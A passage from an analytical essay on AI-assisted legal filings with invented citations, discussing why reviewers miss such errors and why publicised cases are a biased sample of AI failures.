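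The trial court's mistake poses the most serious problem for the second reply. Two qualified readers had a duty to check the citations, and searching a legal database would have exposed the errors. Extra reviewers don't help much if each assumes that another has already checked.

These cases don't show how often review fails. A hundred known filings with invented citations could be one in a thousand AI-assisted filings or one in a million, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without incident. Courts are issuing more decisions on fabricated authorities, but that could be because more lawyers use AI, opponents check citations more often, or reviewers have become careless. We also rarely know how much review the work received. If a lawyer never opened the cited cases, the failure reflects that lawyer's habits and is weak evidence of what a careful reviewer would catch.

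The known cases are also a biased sample of errors. Anyone can prove within minutes that a citation is invented, but a missing precedent or a wrong assumption in a financial model may never be noticed, or may be mistaken for an honest difference of opinion. Public scandals therefore probably involve fabrication more often, and omissions less often, than failures overall.
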